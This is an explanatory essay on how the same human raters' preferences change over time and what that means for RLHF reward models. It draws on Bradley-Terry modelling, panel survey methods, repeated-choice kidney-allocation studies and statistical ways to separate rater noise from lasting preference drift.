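# Preference change in the same raters over time and what it means for reward models

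## What does a reward model assume about its raters, and what can asking them again show?

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a model whose scores reproduce those choices as closely as possible. They then use the scores to guide the training of the AI system. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard way to turn a large language model, a system that generates text, into a usable assistant.

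The people who make the choices, called raters, usually judge a given comparison once, and developers use that answer for as long as they use the dataset. This is harmless if preferences don't change. But when Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked the same participants to make the same choices between kidney patients several times, the answers changed 6 to 20% of the time. A changed answer could be a slip or a new preference, and a reward model ought to treat the two very differently.

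### From a comparison to a trained system

RLHF normally starts from a language model that has already learned to write from a huge body of text and then to imitate good example answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any mistake about the raters therefore carries over into the finished system.

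The bridge from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

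Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple account of how people choose. Each answer has a fixed reward. When choosing, the rater perceives that reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. If a rater picks A on Monday and B on Friday, the only possible explanation under this account is that the disturbances differed between the two days, because the rewards are fixed.

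Developers train the reward model by finding the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice, they maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). The sum includes neither the rater's identity nor the date, so a choice from January counts the same as one from December, and a single function r has to fit both. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise describes the usual practice of training a single reward model as relying on preferences being both stable over time and similar across people.

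Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens when there is no stable target. They let the score depend on the rater's state at the time of judging, such as fatigue or distress. The reward model then fits the average of the choice probabilities over all the states in the data. The same arithmetic applies when preferences change over time. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time in the first half of a project and 30% of the time in the second, with equal numbers of comparisons in each. The pooled figure is 50%, so the fitted gap between A and B is zero, just as it would be if the raters had been indifferent throughout.

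If raters' departures from a stable target are independent and centred on it, they behave like extra noise, and more data will shrink their effect. If the departures lean in one direction, more data won't remove the bias. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, which uses invented numbers, 20% of the comparisons come from raters whose state raises their preference for a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. That moves the pooled preference by three points, say from 50 to 53%, and the score gap by about 0.12. The later training step can magnify this shift. Developers usually penalise the language model for straying from its starting point, and in the ideal case the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. Nobody has measured the shift in a working pipeline.

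Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, criticises the assumption more bluntly. Economists can justify a single numerical utility if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, and Lambert argues that RLHF satisfies essentially none of them, partly because preferences drift both during and after labelling. That is a fair objection to reading the score as a true measure of what people want. It is a weaker objection to the formula, which can simply summarise choices and would work just as well if the score depended on the date. Some newer reward models do include time, but developers need observations from more than one date to fit them, and what they can learn depends on how they collect those observations.

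### Three ways to collect the data

A cross-section collects data from each person on one occasion. Most preference datasets are cross-sections, even when collection takes months, because each rater works for a single stretch and then leaves. A repeated cross-section collects data again later from new people in the same population. A panel collects data from the same people more than once, and each round is called a wave.

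Survey researchers distinguish net change, the change in the total, from gross change, which *Longitudinal Surveys* (Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf, 2020) defines as a count of every individual who changed. A repeated cross-section supports estimates of net change only, while a panel supports estimates of both.

Take 100 raters who choose between a short reply and a long one. At the first wave 60 of them prefer the short reply. At the second wave the same 100 people answer again, and again 60 prefer the short one. Laid out person by person, the answers might look like this:

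| | Short at wave 2 | Long at wave 2 | Total at wave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short at wave 1 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Long at wave 1 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total at wave 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Fifteen people went from short to long and fifteen went the other way, so 30% of the raters changed their answer while the total stayed the same. The encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* treats this kind of grid, the turnover table, as the starting point of all panel analysis. Without a panel, we have only the totals in the margins, from which we can infer very little about the inside of the table. Two totals of 60 are equally compatible with nobody switching and with 80 people switching, 40 in each direction.

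A reward model trained on either wave would favour the short reply by about 0.41. A developer who wants one model for everybody needs only the total, which is stable, so the switching doesn't affect that model. But it matters to a developer who wants to tailor the AI to individuals, because the first-wave answer would be out of date for three people in ten. Even a developer who cares only about the total has a reason to ask why people switched, since whether the thirty switches were careless answers or considered changes of mind affects the grounds for expecting 60% again next year.

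Poverty statistics show the same pattern in real data. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023), in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, recall that the US Census Bureau reported little net change in the poverty rate during the 1970s, while a panel that followed families over those years showed that the poor families were not the same ones throughout. However, their own formula for gross change averages the signed individual differences among people present at both waves. Opposite switches cancel, so the average is zero in the example of the 100 raters, and an analyst who relied on it would miss the switches even with panel data.

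Panels also measure net change more precisely than separate samples do, because most people's answers resemble their earlier ones. For the numbers in the table, the standard error of the change between waves is about 5.5 percentage points for a panel of 100 people and about 6.9 points for two separate samples of 100.

### Why an answer changes

Asking the same raters again shows who changed, but the researcher also has to repeat the question. If the second wave used new pairs of answers, a difference might come from the pairs. A comparison that a rater has already judged is called a repeated item. Raters' response instability is how often they answer a repeated item differently, for whatever reason, and it has at least four causes.

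One possible reason for a switch is noise, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as random error. A rater may misread an answer, get tired, or find the two answers about equally good. Suppose that none of the 100 raters' preferences change, that about 66 of them prefer short replies, and that each rater chooses the reply they don't prefer 18% of the time at each wave. The expected result is the table above, with 60 raters choosing the short reply at each wave and 15 switching in each direction. Two waves of a single repeated item therefore cannot show that anybody changed their mind.

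Raters' answers may also change as they gain experience, which is a learning effect. Someone who has judged several hundred replies may have learned to spot padding, or may understand the instructions better than on the first day. Such a change grows with tenure, the amount of rating a person has done, and could occur even if the person still wants the same things from an AI.

Preference drift is a lasting change in what a rater prefers. For example, a person who starts a demanding job may come to want short replies and keep wanting them. The line between preference drift and better information is not sharp. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings of an AI's answers after acting on them. A person who discovers that an answer was wrong has learned something about the answer but still prefers accurate answers.

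Finally, the AI may have influenced the rater. People who spend months with a chatbot that writes long replies may come to expect long replies. This possibility depends on their exposure, meaning the AI behaviour they have experienced up to the time of the answer. Such influence makes the training circular, because the raters' later choices partly reflect the earlier system, and a reward model trained on those choices passes the effect on to the next system.

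The four can act together, and a single switch doesn't show which of them caused it. What looks like noise is also not always independent across raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material, so a temporary state could push many of them the same way at once. Their evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderation, and whether strain alters preference ratings is untested.

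A group's average preference can also change without any individual changing, if the mix of people changes. Suppose 50% of new raters and 70% of experienced raters prefer short replies, and nobody's preference changes. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 60%. If experienced raters later supply three quarters of the answers, the average is 65%, and the reward model's gap grows from 0.41 to 0.62. To a developer with no record of who answered, it would look as if raters had come to like short replies more. The entry *Longitudinal Research* makes the general point using occupations, noting that ageing and migration change the population between two censuses and that repeated cross-sections mask this. A changing mix can just as easily cancel out a real change in preferences. A panel avoids the problem only while its members stay, since those who drop out may differ from those who remain.

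### What preference datasets record

To separate these explanations, an analyst needs to know who made each judgement, when, whether that person had judged the same comparison before, and what AI behaviour they had encountered in between. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the typical RLHF dataset contains the prompt, the candidate answers, the label and often timestamps. It includes rater identifiers less reliably, and usually lacks a history of what the rater had seen, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. Much of the data is also not public. Lambert notes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it, and that contracts with data vendors often restrict release.

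PRISM is among the better-documented public datasets, so it is a good test of what the best records can show. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and surveyed them about their backgrounds and how they thought an AI should behave. Of these, 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

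Every rating in PRISM has a pseudonymous identifier that links it to the person's survey, and every conversation has a date and time. This is more than most datasets offer, and it lets an analyst check, for example, whether a change in the average comes from a change in who was rating. PRISM also has some information about raters' exposure to language models. Participants reported how often they used them (110 of the 1,500 said every day), and the full text of each conversation shows what they saw during the study. PRISM does not record what the chatbots they used before the study were like.

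But PRISM is a cross-section. Kirk and colleagues collected all of it between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and the task took a participant 70 minutes on average. A few people spread the work over several sittings, and the longest recorded survey lasted about six days, but there was no second wave. Participants also wrote their own prompts, which was a strength in other respects but left the study without repeated items. The 8,011 conversations open with 7,811 different prompts. Where several people happened to ask nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists, the researchers could compare them with each other, but not with themselves at a later date.

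PRISM comes closest to asking raters the same thing twice in its questions about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Participants rated the importance of each quality once in the survey, and after each conversation they rated how much it had mattered in their choice of the best answer. The two sets of ratings correlate only weakly. This doesn't show that preferences changed within the hour, because the survey question was about AI models in general and the later one was about a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the conversations, the models or the design of the task account for the mismatch.

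## How often do people change their answer to the same comparison?

Kirk and colleagues did not repeat items in PRISM, and few people who collect ratings of AI replies do. The best figures on how often people change their answers come from studies of kidney allocation. Two overlapping teams of researchers showed people pairs of imaginary patients, asked which patient should receive the only available kidney, and mixed the same few pairs into every session. These choices have the same form as RLHF comparisons, and both teams analysed them with the Bradley-Terry model.

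### Ten sessions in two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of up to ten sessions each, held five days a week for two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. In Study One, the patients differed in years of life they stood to gain, child dependents, past drinking and criminal record. In Study Two, they differed in years gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Most pairs were random combinations, but six appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer. They analysed everyone who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study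 Two.

A rater's stability on a repeated item is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%.

| Repeated items | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy items, both studies | 99% or more | about 99% |
| Study One, first hard item | 92.0% | 95.3% |
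| Study One, second hard item | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, third hard item | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, first hard item | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, second hard item | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, third hard item | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Four of the six hard items in Study One were controversial, with less than 75% agreement, and average instability on those four was between 10.3 and 14.2%. Boerstler and colleagues give a range of 10 to 18% in their abstract, but no item in their results reaches 18%. Individual stability on the controversial items ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed their answer on any repeated item.

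On the second hard item in Study Two, the pooled answers split almost evenly, so a model fitted to them would treat the two patients as nearly equal. Yet the average rater gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the even split therefore came from raters disagreeing with each other, and relatively little from individual raters changing their answers.

A rater with 14% instability gives their unusual answer 14% of the time. If asked the same question twice, they will contradict themselves 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), because either answer can be the unusual one. Allowing for the spread between raters, the average contradiction rate for the controversial items in Study Two is about one in five.

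### A larger panel

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people and more complicated patients, each described by eight features. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each person saw each of them six to ten times. In two of these comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were tied. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

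Their formula for the response stability of rater i on item S is

RS(S; i) = (times i chose the dominant response to S) / (times i saw S),

where the dominant response is the one the rater chose at least half the time. RS therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, and instability is 1 − RS. In the sentence that introduces the formula, Keswani and colleagues describe RS as the share of answers that *deviate* from the dominant response. That must be a slip, since such a share could never exceed 0.5.

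Average instability was between 6 and 20%, and it was lowest on the two lopsided items. These figures probably understate how unstable the least stable raters were, because whichever answer a rater gives more often counts as dominant. A rater who tossed a coin every time would score an average RS of about 0.66 with six repeats and 0.62 with ten, so pure guessing would appear as instability of 34 to 38%, not 50%.

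### Close calls and slow answers

Both teams found that people changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's choices that scored each patient as a weighted sum of features, and used the gap between two patients' scores to measure how easy the choice was for that rater. On the controversial items in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, the gap and stability had a rank correlation of 0.54. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. In one easy item, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial items, but stability was still 99%.

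Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either. For all three controversial items in Study Two, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 11.4 seconds against 10.0 for the first item, 13.7 against 9.1 for the second, and 12.4 against 9.1 for the third. A pop-up window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of trials, so if many of the unusual answers were misclicks, people didn't notice them. Keswani and colleagues' larger panel also suggests that haste isn't the cause. Stability was lower for difficult items and for raters who spread their attention over many features, and modestly lower for raters who took longer.

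Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability is not just random noise, but the links don't establish that. A Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores and random errors also predicts more changes on close calls. With a score gap of 2, a rater picks the less favoured option 12% of the time, and with a gap of 0.5, 38% of the time. The results do provide evidence against a simpler kind of noise, in which people make errors at the same rate on every question.

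It isn't clear that developers should deal with changed answers by dropping close comparisons, because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, these are the most informative about where a rater draws the line. Raters answer easy comparisons reliably, but nearly all of them give the same answers.

### Does disagreement grow with time?

The repeated items made up only a small part of each session, so both teams used the other answers too. They fitted a separate model to each rater's choices in each session, then checked how often a rater's models from two sessions made the same prediction.

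Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person, each fitted to 60 answers from a different session, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. More than half of the disagreement would arise even if people answered with perfect consistency, because 60 answers are not many to fit a model to. When the researchers simulated raters who followed one rule without error, the session models still agreed on only 88 to 89% of pairs. Models of two different participants agreed on 73 to 75% of pairs, only about six points less than two models of the same participant.

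Keswani and colleagues corrected for agreement by chance. Their measure of model stability between two sessions is

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, estimated on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by luck. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

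Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (Keswani and colleagues call the correlation positive in one sentence, but the coefficient and their plot are both negative.) The correlation is weak, but if raters only made independent errors, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart, so some change seems to have built up over time. It need not have been a change in moral views, because a longer gap usually also meant more practice in between, and all the sessions fell within about two weeks.

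Study Two and the larger panel allowed a more direct check, because people saw each repeated item twice in the same session. Boerstler and colleagues included the second showing specifically to test stability within sessions. If people contradict themselves as often within a session (about 22 minutes in the larger panel) as they do across a week, a change of preference would explain little of the inconsistency. Neither team reports the two rates separately, so the published figures of 10 to 18% and 6 to 20% mix changes within minutes with changes over days.

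### Four groups of raters

People differed a good deal in how they wavered. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median of average response stability, and again at the median of model stability added up over consecutive sessions:

| | Similar models across sessions | Different models across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers to repeated items | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable answers to repeated items | 55 | 153 |

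The two measures usually rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The second measure is a sum, so people who attended fewer sessions would have lower totals unless the researchers adjusted for attendance. Some people may therefore be in the right-hand column only because they came less often.

In both groups with stable answers, raters relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have tired and stopped reading the whole table, or they may have worked out what they cared about. The 55 people with unstable answers but similar models kept weighing many features in much the same way. They may have had a settled approach that left many of the options nearly tied.

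The 153 people who were unstable on both measures also weighed many features, but their weights changed. Keswani and colleagues support this with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift". But their measure of shift adds up squared changes since the first session, so it can never fall, and a strong positive correlation is partly built in. These people also answered faster than the 55, which fits shorter deliberation at least as well as a real change in their values.

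This group's answers were hard to predict. A Bradley-Terry neural network trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers showed a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a rater gives an unusual answer to an item one time in five, a model that always predicts the rater's usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

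Unavoidable error of this kind should stay constant after training, so Keswani and colleagues trained each personal model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and the rise fell just short of significance for session 2 (p = 0.06). The growth was slow. If the regression uses natural logarithms, each doubling of the number of comparisons added between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points to a starting error of roughly 20 to 27%. For these raters, a model's initial error was much larger than the error added over the following days.

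### Similar prompts in existing datasets

Since almost no RLHF dataset contains planned repeats, some researchers look for accidental ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on an old finding from survey research that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and give a different answer when asked again. To look for this in preference data, they searched two datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated.

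Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*, to check whether people score similar prompts consistently. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together, and paired prompts whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in *PluriHarms*. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were 15 or more points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (35.7%).

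These percentages are much weaker evidence than the kidney figures because the items were only similar, and differences between items can explain differences in their scores. There is good reason to think this often happened in both datasets.

In PRISM, people rated several models' replies to the same prompt, so a matching prompt doesn't guarantee a matching reply. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, so in more than half of the pairs the person rated two different replies. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use a much larger pool of pairs at the same similarity of 0.9 and find 54.9% inconsistent. The rate stays between 54 and 55% however strictly they match the prompts. Closer matching should have lowered the rate if differences between prompts were causing the inconsistency, but differences between replies could easily keep it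 that high.

Only 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, reply and model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 pairs reflected no real preference, and that in another 14 people had formed a preference on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West was balanced or evasive. These pairs don't show how often people change their scores, because the researchers do not report how many identical replies received similar scores. They also don't necessarily show change over time, because most people finished PRISM in little over an hour. After the opening message, people rated two replies from the same model side by side, so some of the identical replies may have been on the screen together.

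The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues generated the prompts as variants of the same request at different levels of harm and kept up to two variants of each, so two similar prompts may well differ by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that ought to affect the rating. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The wording may have mattered even for these three pairs. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Since the group as a whole rated one prompt higher, people probably saw a difference between the two.

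The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency for this claim. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared the variance of the person's ratings within the theme with the variance in random sets of that person's ratings, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But a theme can contain mild and severe prompts, and a careful rater who tells them apart will also have a high variance.

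The 18.7% figure is also doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.7% comes from adding these counts to get 28 prompts, but removing the less consistent raters changed only 11% of the verdicts. Some verdicts would also flip with any random half of the raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random halves.

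### AI replies judged twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small study in which people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They kept their original choice 74% of the time when they had first called that reply "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

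The answer changed in 32% of cases, compared with roughly one in five for two answers to a controversial kidney item. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the kidney studies forced a choice, while participants here could also answer "about the same", and switching to or from that answer appears to count as a change. The share of outright reversals was probably lower. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 points either way, and accounting for the fact that they came from only ten people would widen it.

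The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgements. It correctly predicted 72.8% of these for people whose judgements were not in the training data. The returning participants reproduced their own "much better" judgements only slightly more often, 73.9% of the time. If that rate holds for the rest of the sample, a good part of the model's remaining error may come from raters changing their answers, and a better model could do little to reduce it.

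Raters can be much more consistent about AI replies when asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. Allowing a one-point difference makes this a more lenient test, since a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" on a preference scale is also one point. But similarity is also closer to an observable property, and raters can judge it without deciding what they want from a chatbot.

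Theננmain lesson from the kidney studies for AI replies is that people repeat their answer when one option is clearly better for them and waver when the choice is close. The small study of AI replies found the same pattern, with strong preferences more stable than slight ones. The percentages from the kidney studies don't apply to AI replies, because they depend on how many close calls a dataset contains, and the kidney researchers deliberately included some. Judging a page of prose also differs from judging a table of eight features, because a rater may spot an error on the second reading that they missed on the first, which would make answers about AI replies less stable. But a distinctive reply is easier to remember than a shuffled table, and a rater who remembers an answer may just repeat it. All of these repeats took place within about two weeks, while a preference dataset can remain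 in use for years.

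## How can a change of preference be told from noise?

If a rater sees the same comparison again after a minute and again after a month, a careless slip is equally likely both times, but a lasting change of preference is much more likely after the month. An analyst can therefore separate noise from changes of preference by comparing how often raters reverse their choices after short and long gaps.

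### Errors and switches

Take a rater with a fixed preference for A over B who answers against it with probability e. By the same arithmetic as for the kidney choices, two answers differ with probability

f = 2e(1 − e).

If e is 0.1, f is 18%, however much time passes between the answers.

Now suppose the preference itself can switch, with probability s from one session to the next, and that each switch lasts until the next one. After k sessions, the rater's preference differs from the original if the number of switches is odd, which has probability

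d = (1 − (1 − 2s)^k) / 2.

If the preference is the same on both occasions, the answers differ with probability f, as before. If it has changed, they differ with probability 1 − f, because then they match only when exactly one is an error. Overall, the chance that two answers differ is

D = (1 − d)f + d(1 − f) = f + d(1 − 2f).

When s is 0.02, D is 18% within a session, 19.3% after one session and 22.8% after four. Most changed answers are still noise. Of the raters who answer differently, only 8.5% have a different preference after one session, and 27% after four.

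Disagreement between repeats within a session measures the noise directly, because preferences have almost no time to change. Test-retest studies likewise treat disagreement over a short interval as unreliability. Once f is known, the formula gives the drift, which is the share of raters whose preference has changed. After four sessions, it is (22.8 − 18) / 0.64, or about 7.5%.

Without repeats within a session, an analyst needs at least three waves. Two waves give a single figure, 19.3%, which fits e = 0.1 with s = 0.02 but fits e = 0.108 with no switching just as well. A third wave adds the disagreement across two sessions, 20.5%. The formula for D can be rewritten as

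1 − 2D = (1 − 2e)² (1 − 2s)^k,

which is 0.614 for one session and 0.590 for two. The noise term is the same in both, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio is 0.96, which means that s is 0.02, and e follows from either figure.

It's best to have both kinds of repeat, because some noise lasts for a whole session. Suppose nobody's preference changes for good, but in 1% of sessions a mood reverses the rater's preference until the next day. Repeats within a session would still disagree 18% of the time, and repeats one session apart 19.3% of the time, just as with real drift. But repeats four sessions apart would also disagree 19.3% of the time, whereas real drift would have raised that to 22.8%.

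### The dispute over unstable answers

Survey researchers have argued about unstable answers since 1964, when Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* analysed a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected by chance. Answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 as accurately as answers from 1958 did, which means s is close to zero in the model above.

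Converse concluded that some voters had fixed opinions, while the rest had none and answered at random, which researchers now call having a non-attitude. He tested this idea on a question about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. If he was right, everyone who changed sides between the first two waves was guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. Those who stayed on the same side would be a mixture of people with opinions and people who had guessed the same side twice. The model predicted a correlation between second and third answers of 0.00 for those who changed sides and 0.47 for those who did not, and Converse found 0.004 and 0.49. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group who really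 had changed their minds.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same panel and attributed the inconsistency to vague questions and response categories. In his model, people have opinions, but this vagueness makes their answers vary around those opinions. He estimated that this measurement error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also found only slight differences between groups of voters in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with an electorate split into people who know their opinions and people who guess.

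Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, that both sides agreed true change was rare. They disagreed about where the noise came from, and Converse's test is weaker evidence on that than it looks. Suppose that 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% toss a coin. Then 65% will take the same side twice. The figure is the same if everybody has a fixed opinion but answers against it 23% of the time. A third wave doesn't help if we count only which side people take. In both cases, 47.5% take the same side all three times, and half of those who switch between the first two waves keep their new side in the third. More repeats would distinguish the two cases. If people were asked ten times, 30% would give the same answer every time in the first case and only 8% in the second.

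Reward model developers should care whether raters are answering at random or have real preferences that they report noisily. Random answers contain no information about what people want, so discarding them loses nothing, whereas noisy answers become informative when there are enough of them. Smith cites evidence that at least some people answer without an opinion. When surveys offer an explicit "don't know", the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, it rose from 4.7 to 22.4%. If a rating tool forces a choice, these people look the same as people with opinions. Smith also doubts that a sharp line separates having an opinion from having none.

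### A test for lasting change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting change in 183 items from the US General Social Survey. They used three panels from 2006 to 2014, each of which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Their model predicts a person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

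Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of those two answers. If people's answers fluctuate around settled dispositions, the two earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update their views and the changes last, the first answer adds nothing once the second is known, and φ approaches 1.

For 75 of the 183 items, the data favoured a φ of exactly 0.5, and most estimates for the full set were between 0.5 and 0.6. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most of the change in the survey is error or short-term fluctuation. The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed some lasting change at a time when public debate on the subject was shifting.

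However, φ can be low even when some people change. In the example with 10% errors and 2% switching, every switch is lasting, but φ is only 0.54. Errors pull it towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge.

Kiley and Vaisey also seem to undercount the people who changed. In their example, a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of these kept the new answer at the third. If all the changes were noise, about half of the 257, or 129, would have kept the new answer by chance. Kiley and Vaisey therefore count about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as showing lasting change. But if 37 people had really changed and the other 220 changes were noise, half of those 220 people would have kept their new answer by chance, which gives 37 + 110 = 147. The better estimate is therefore 37 people, or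 1.6%. If Kiley and Vaisey calculated their other rates in the same way (under 1% for most items and never above 5%), those should be doubled too.

Even if only 2% of people changed their preference in each interval, 28% would have a preference different from their original one after twenty intervals. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while a growing number of studies using long panels find changes after major life transitions. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers now broadly agree that lasting change in adulthood is uncommon for most attitudes, though some people change substantially. This research concerns attitudes such as political and moral views, and preferences between chatbot replies might well be less stable.

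### A level, a slope and an occasion

The switching model treats a preference as either A or B, but many preferences probably change gradually. A mixed model can describe this. Let the score gap between A and B for rater i in session t be

z = uᵢ + bᵢt + wᵢₜ,

and let the chance that the rater picks A be σ(z), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term, uᵢ, is the rater's stable level. The slope bᵢ is how fast that rater's preference moves, and wᵢₜ is occasion noise, a temporary shift that affects the whole session. A rater with a level of 1 and a slope of −0.5 per session starts out choosing A 73% of the time and, apart from occasion noise, chooses it only 27% of the time four sessions later.

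The model is "mixed" because it estimates both the group's averages and the spread of individuals around them. The average slope shows whether raters are moving in the same direction. Kiley and Vaisey's φ doesn't detect a shared shift, because the constant α absorbs it. The spread of the slopes shows whether individuals are moving in different directions, which could leave the average slope at zero.

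An analyst can tell slopes from occasion noise by how the variance of the change in z grows with the gap between sessions. For two sessions k apart, that variance is k² Var(b) + 2 Var(w), where b is the slope and w is the occasion noise. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the occasion noise has one of 0.5, the variance is 0.51 for a gap of one session, 0.66 for four and 1.5 for ten. With only two sessions, the analyst can't separate slopes from noise, because a straight line fits any two points.

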